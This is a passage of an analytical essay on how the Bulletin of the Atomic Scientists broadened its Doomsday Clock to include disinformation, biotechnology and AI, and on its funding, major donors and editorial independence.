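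When the board moved the Clock to two minutes to midnight in 2018, it judged that the year's greatest risks were nuclear, above all North Korea's weapons program. New technologies were not the main reason for the move, but the board included internet deception campaigns in the situation that it thought justified it. It also criticized Facebook and Google for being slow to prevent misuse of their services.

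In January 2019 the board explained more fully how it thought information could endanger a civilization. It argued, in a statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2018 annual report, that social media lets propagandists reach the whole world cheaply and tailor messages to narrow groups. Those messages, the board said, exploit people's prejudices and replace argument with "fantasy and rage", leaving the public unable to recognize the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change or agree on what to do about them. The board considered this more insidious than a "cyber Armageddon" of blackouts and financial collapse.

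The board still counted only two existential threats, but it also wrote that information warfare "undermines civilization generally", which would be a serious harm even without a nuclear war. It never fully reconciled these positions. Its main concern about AI was still autonomous weapons, while in biology it discussed a new event, the editing of a human genome in China. It also wrote that hackers might sabotage power or financial networks so severely that the victim would respond with military force, possibly including nuclear weapons.

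### From the pandemic to AI

The board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight in January 2020. Bronson blamed nuclear and climate dangers, and leaders who undermined scientific and legal ways of managing them. The new coronavirus was not a reason for the move, although China had confirmed days earlier that it could pass between people. De George reported that one member arrived late to the announcement because of high-level meetings about the virus, which still seemed a distant threat.

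A year later Covid-19 had killed millions, and the board left the Clock where it was. De George attributed the board's charge that "online lying literally killed" to the 2020 statement, but it fits the January 2021 statement, which looked back on 2020. The board treated the pandemic as a demonstration of its 2019 argument, since false information had weakened the response to a physical danger, but it did not treat the pandemic as doomsday. In what is probably the same statement, the Bulletin urged leaders to counter disinformation to avoid an existential catastrophe that "would dwarf anything it has yet seen".

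The board next moved the Clock in January 2023, to 90 seconds to midnight, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It kept the Clock there in 2024, after the first full year of ChatGPT. By then some prominent researchers were calling AI an existential danger, while others thought this distracted from the harm AI was already doing. The board reported the disagreement without taking a side.

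That February, Daniel Holz described disinformation as existential and AI as too uncertain to judge. This distinction helps explain why disinformation had counted in the Clock for seven years while AI still had not. The board could cite elections and a pandemic as evidence about disinformation, but for AI it would have had to forecast what future systems could do. The distinction is reasonable but imperfect, because Holz also thought AI could make disinformation worse. By his own indirect test, AI was already contributing to an existential threat, whatever it might later do by itself.

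In January 2025 the board moved the Clock by one second. It asked leaders to tackle the possible misuse of biology and new technologies, as well as its two older threats (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025)). If the board kept to its usual calendar, it agreed on this in November 2024, while Bronson was still in charge.

The 2026 statement, issued under Bronson's successor, was the first to follow a full year without her. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blamed the four-second move on a "failure of leadership". It listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" and misused biotechnology alongside nuclear war and climate change, and called them all "these existential risks". The board had once reserved that group for nuclear weapons and climate change; it now included AI, though it described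 the threat as "potential".

The board worried about AI for several reasons. Someone might use it to design pathogens that people have no effective defense against. The United States, Russia and China were building it into their militaries, and the Trump administration had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety. Language models still produced false information while institutions adopted them for critical processes, and AI could make disinformation campaigns more powerful. The board's most extreme technological warning was about mirror bacteria, which might evade normal biological controls and spread through every ecosystem. It called this a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth".

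AI became more prominent as the news spread. In its statement, the board discussed nuclear weapons first and at greater length than AI. The press release, reposted by the Indian antinuclear group CNDP (2026), listed disruptive technologies such as AI among the "major factors" in the Clock's setting. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) then put AI first, ahead of climate change and nuclear war.

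### Objections to a wider Clock

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the Clock follows no objective indicator of nuclear security. It stood farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007, partly because the Bulletin had by then redefined doomsday to include climate change. The Bulletin answers that the 1962 crisis ended within weeks, and the board wrote in 2017 that it concentrates on "long-term trends". Bronson addressed the change of definition in her Kroc Institute article, replying to critics like Pinker that the Clock shows only whether humanity is at greater risk than before.

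Her reply justifies adding a threat, but it does not make the old and new settings comparable. In 1953 the Clock stood at two minutes because of hydrogen bombs alone. A reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two minutes and 85 seconds comes from nuclear weapons and how much from dangers that nobody counted in 1953. Each addition has made the board's second question, about all the earlier years, harder to answer.

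Others have objected to the lack of a method. Alex Barasch wrote in *Slate* in 2018 that the Bulletin neither explained nor tried to quantify how it arrived at a time, and that permanent high alert did not help policy or science. The Bulletin defends the time as a warning that the written statement explains. In 2019 the board asked readers to take an unchanged Clock as "a stark warning" and not as a sign of stability, and in 2025 it called its one-second move "a stark signal". That defense is fair for a symbol, but people are more likely to read the Clock as a measurement when it uses smaller units, and sixteen experts cannot distinguish 90 seconds from 89 through discussion.

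Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk then at Oxford, worried that mixing so many threats together could paralyze people, who do better with narrower tasks such as preventing the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. The board has responded to this kind of worry by ending its statements with specific requests. These also provide a rough check on whether technology has crowded out the nuclear warning. In 2019, three of the six requests were about nuclear weapons and military incidents, two were about climate, and one was about information technology. Of the four in 2026, one covered nuclear arsenals, missile defense and testing, one covered renewable energy, one covered both mirror life and AI's use in biological weapons, and one asked the three largest powers to discuss military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

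Technology's share of the requests grew from one in six to two in four. But one of those two was largely about keeping AI from causing a nuclear war, which an antinuclear organization might have asked for anyway. The nuclear warning is still prominent in the statements, but the single number on the clock face has become harder to interpret.

### Alexandra Bell's priorities

Bell, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department before succeeding Bronson, has talked more about how the threats connect than about how they rank. When Lin returned to the board in June 2026 after a year's absence, Bell said his knowledge of nuclear risks and of disruptive technologies, including AI, mattered more as the two "continue to intertwine". Her first example was how AI affects nuclear escalation (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and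 Security Board* (2026)). Bronson similarly described technology as a threat multiplier, but Bell puts the nuclear danger more clearly at the center.

The board's new members under Bell fit the same pattern. Jill Hruby, who joined in July 2025, had run the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* (2025). Jeffrey Lewis, who joined with Lin, is an expert on China's nuclear forces. He also serves on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, but Bell welcomed him for his knowledge of nuclear risks in Asia and his skill with open-source intelligence, and did not mention AI.

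## Who paid for the wider mission

Donations paid for most of what the Bulletin did under Bronson. At its 2018 annual dinner, Steve Ramsey, a member of the Governing Board, said supporters provided 85% of its income. The magazine brought in 11% of operating revenue that year. Bronson could therefore widen the mission only if donors wanted her to or did not mind. The accounts show how much donors gave more clearly than what they gave it for. In 2017 and 2018 the Bulletin did not divide its income or spending by subject, so those accounts don't show what it spent on disruptive technologies.

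### Did the budget and staff double?

The Bulletin's official biography of Bronson credits her with doubling both. The table shows the Bulletin's spending with and without donated work, meaning the articles, legal advice and other services that people provided for free. The Bulletin estimates the value of this work and counts it as both income and expense. All figures are in millions of dollars.

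| Year | Total spending | Spending without donated work | New foundation grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.98 | 1.44 | 0.22 |
| 2017 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| 2018 | 2.47 | 1.70 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 1.48 |
| 2020 | 2.93 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| Year to June 2024 | 3.67 | 2.89 | 0.42 |
| Year to June 2025 | 3.5 | about 2.8 | about 0.7 |

The Bulletin reported spending $2.57 million in 2018. A year later it corrected this figure by moving about $99,000 of website costs from expenses to assets. In 2021 it switched to a fiscal year that starts in July, and its 2024 report gives no spending totals for the two years before.

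The Bulletin's spending, excluding donated work, almost exactly doubled between 2016 and the year to June 2024. Including donated work, it grew by 85%. The first measure is fairer because a higher estimate of the value of free articles does not give the Bulletin more money to spend. American consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over the same period, so the doubling was a real increase of about 55%. The starting point is also a year late, since Bronson arrived in February 2015. Even so, the claim about the budget holds up.

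The claim that the staff doubled is harder to confirm. The annual reports list 11 staff members for 2017, 11 for 2018 and 13 for 2019, not counting advisers, consultants, contributing editors and a university liaison. If the staff did double, most of the hiring must have happened before the end of 2017 or after 2019. Hiring after 2019 is plausible, since spending grew by more than half between 2019 and 2024.

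### Why a single year's income misleads

The figures in the last column of the table vary widely because of an accounting rule. An American nonprofit has to record a multiyear grant as income in the year the foundation awards it, even if most of the money arrives later. In the Bulletin's 2017 annual report, Bronson gave the example of a two-year grant of $500,000. The Bulletin would report $500,000 of revenue in the first year and nothing in the second, although it would spend the money fairly evenly over both.

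She had in mind the two-year grants of $540,000 and $500,000 that the Bulletin won in 2017 and recorded in full that year. None of that $1.04 million appeared as new revenue in 2018, when the Bulletin was still spending it, and its net assets fell by about $500,000. Someone comparing the two years could mistakenly conclude that foundations had lost interest.

To even this out, the Bulletin treats the later part of such a grant as restricted, which means it sets the money aside for a later year or a particular purpose and releases it when the time comes. Measured this way, the foundation money available to spend rose by 56% between 2017 and 2018, from about $598,000 to $933,000, even though new grants fell by 70%.

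The cycle began again in 2019 with two-year grants of $550,000 and $700,000. In its 2020 accounts, the Bulletin recorded a forgiven federal pandemic loan of $194,000 as grant revenue.

### The largest donors

Three donors gave $100,000 or more in 2017: Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, and Mary Patricia Dougherty, a Texas businesswoman. The Holthues Trust replaced Dougherty in this group in 2018, and the group stayed the same in 2019 and 2020.

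Dougherty gave privately held stock worth $375,000, the largest gift the Bulletin had received from an individual. She ran an energy-tracking company and cared about conservation and a green economy. She said she gave because a free press is fundamental to democracy and because she wanted to engage "tomorrow's leaders", and she did not mention AI. The Holthues Trust also helped pay for the Bulletin's exhibition, mainly about nuclear weapons and climate change, at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry.

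The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had both supported the Bulletin long before Bronson arrived. According to its list of grants, Carnegie gave $500,000 in 2011 and $750,000 in 2014, both under the heading of nuclear security. The two grants that followed under Bronson were smaller than the 2014 grant, at $540,000 in 2017 and $550,000 in 2019. Carnegie listed both under the broader heading of international peace and security. That might reflect the Bulletin's wider mission, but Carnegie had used the same heading for a small grant in 2005. MacArthur made 22 grants to the Bulletin between 1986 and 2021, worth a total of $9.85 million.

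These lists also help identify who gave the big two-year grants. Carnegie gave the $540,000 and $550,000 grants, and MacArthur gave the $700,000 grant. MacArthur almost certainly gave the $500,000 grant in 2017, because it was the only other foundation in that year's top group. If each grant is spread evenly over two years, the two foundations covered about 30% of the Bulletin's spending, excluding donated work, in both 2018 and 2020.

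The MacArthur Foundation's 2019 grant was general support, which the Bulletin could spend on any part of its work. The foundation said it wanted the Bulletin to have the flexibility "to seize opportunities for growth as they arise". A smaller MacArthur grant in 2018, of $50,000 over six months, was for research on relations between the two Koreas and the United States. In September 2025, after Bronson had left, Carnegie Corporation awarded the Bulletin three years of general support. Carnegie put nuclear dangers first but also called the Bulletin a trusted source on "disruptive technologies".

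### Money for biosecurity and AI

The clearest case of donors paying for a newer subject came in the year to June 2022, when new foundation support reached $4.23 million, almost three times the previous high in the table. In her financial commentary for the Bulletin's 2024 annual report, Bronson attributed the 2022 revenue to large multiyear contributions for "our work on bio-risk and more general capacity building". She said spending on specific initiatives had risen to match.

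Bronson did not name the donors or say how much was for biosecurity. The biosecurity portion was less than $4.23 million, since some of the money was for general capacity building, and MacArthur's last grant probably fell in the same fiscal year. The biosecurity money most likely funded the Pathogens Project. The Bulletin already covered biosecurity, so this money expanded its work on the subject.

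There is much less evidence of money for AI. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave the Bulletin part of his earnings from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. He said he admired the Bulletin's recent "shift towards a wider set of existential risks". He is the best example of a donor attracted by the wider mission, but the Bulletin did not publish the amount he gave, and he was not giving for AI alone.

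Some of the people and organizations most closely connected with the Bulletin's AI work gave little or nothing under their own names. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife gave between $1,000 and $4,999 in 2020. Neither Jaan Tallinn nor the Future of Life Institute is on the donor lists for 2017 to 2020. The Stanley Foundation, the Bulletin's partner on the 2018 articles about military AI, is not on that year's list, so it may have contributed work instead of money. All four lists include anonymous donors, one of whom gave at least $50,000 in 2020. None of the named foundations that gave that much was known mainly for funding AI work.

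The Bulletin's annual fundraising evening is a rough test of whether AI appeals to its donors. In November 2024, a week after the American election, the guest was the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and the event raised $225,000. A year later the subject was AI as an existential risk. That evening raised just over $235,000, about 4% more, according to the Bulletin's 2025 annual report. Many of the sponsors were the same Chicago families and board members as the year before, and none of the sponsors was an AI company.

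### MacArthur's departure

MacArthur was one of the largest funders of nuclear security work when it decided to leave the field. It made a final round of grants, which it called a capstone. Yue (2022) reported that the Bulletin was one of six organizations sharing $9.6 million. That is an average of $1.6 million each, though the shares may have differed. MacArthur wrote in *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* that it wanted to preserve a few organizations "critical to the nuclear dialogue". It confirmed in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* (2022) that it would leave once the capstone grants ended.

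MacArthur's 2019 grant gave the Bulletin $350,000 a year, equal to about 17% of its 2020 spending, excluding donated work. MacArthur's final grant was also for general operations, which gave Bronson time to look for a replacement. New foundation support fell to about $204,000 in the year to June 2023 and recovered only to $418,000 the year after. Some drop was inevitable because the previous year's total had been so large, but Bronson also warned in the 2024 report that the Bulletin would have to replace support lost through "recent changes in a major funder's priorities". She was probably referring to MacArthur.

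In the meantime the Bulletin paid some of its costs with money it had set aside. In the year to June 2024 it released $847,000 of restricted funds and added only $450,000 in new ones. Its net assets fell from $3.18 million to $2.57 million, still more than three times their level at the end of 2016. The following year its income and spending were both $3.5 million, although about 12% of the income was earlier money released from restriction. Carnegie's 2025 grant was for three years, a year longer than its grants of 2017 and 2019. So by then MacArthur's departure had strained the Bulletin's finances without forcing a large cut in spending. The biosecurity grants, which were also temporary, were a separate problem.

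### Did the Bulletin widen its mission for the money?

The order of events is evidence against the idea that the Bulletin first took up AI and biotechnology because donors were becoming more interested in them than in nuclear weapons. The Science and Security Board was writing about robots and bioengineering in January 2014, and disruptive technologies were one of the Bulletin's three main topics by its 2017 annual report. Its largest institutional donors through 2020 were mostly long-standing nuclear funders, and the big biosecurity grants came only in the year to June 2022. If Bronson hoped that the new subjects would quickly bring in new foundations, that mostly didn't happen in her first five years.

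The Bulletin may still have hoped that the wider mission would attract donors. Organizations often pursue donors without success, and the 2018 mission statement, which ranked disruptive technologies highly, was partly addressed to donors.

General support better explains how the Bulletin could afford to widen its coverage. MacArthur did not tie its 2019 grant to nuclear articles, so Bronson could spend some of it on disruptive technologies without first finding a donor for them. However, general support did not give anyone a reason to make the change. Bronson also had a financial reason to keep nuclear weapons at the center, because both foundations came to the Bulletin largely through their work on nuclear security and could decline to renew their support.

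The skeptic's argument is stronger for the years after 2021. Donors were paying specifically for biosecurity, and MacArthur's departure gave the Bulletin a reason to look beyond nuclear funders. In the 2025 report, Alexandra Bell told donors that the Bulletin was expanding its work on existential risks and that their support was "central to that growth". By this time funding probably influenced how fast the newer subjects grew, though it had not put them on the agenda.

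### Editorial independence

The Bulletin describes itself as an independent nonprofit, and Bell told donors in 2025 that their support "is what keeps us independent". Her argument relies on having many donors and doesn't limit what any of them may influence. In their financial commentaries for the annual reports, Bronson and Bell do not say whether a donor can suggest a subject, see an article before publication or object to an author. Bronson came closest to addressing donor influence when she called multiyear grants "external validation of our strategy, governance, and impact", but a funder's approval does not show that the Bulletin is independent of that funder.

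Some donors had an interest in what the Bulletin published. In 2020, the Bulletin listed Google's advertising service among its in-kind contributors, two years after the Science and Security Board criticized the company. It still published critical articles on the power of technology companies in 2024 and 2025, so there is no sign that the gift softened its coverage. Horvitz gave the keynote at the 2019 dinner, on the ethics of AI. At the annual meeting the same day, MacArthur's director of nuclear grantmaking, Emma Belcher, shared the stage with the Bulletin's executive chair, Jerry Brown. MacArthur awarded its $700,000 grant that year.

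These connections are common among nonprofits and do not show that a donor interfered with an article. The biosecurity grants raise more concern about donor influence, because a foundation that pays for work on one subject has more reason to care what the Bulletin concludes about it. To judge that influence, readers would need to know who the donors were and what they had agreed with the Bulletin, but Bronson's account of the grants included neither.
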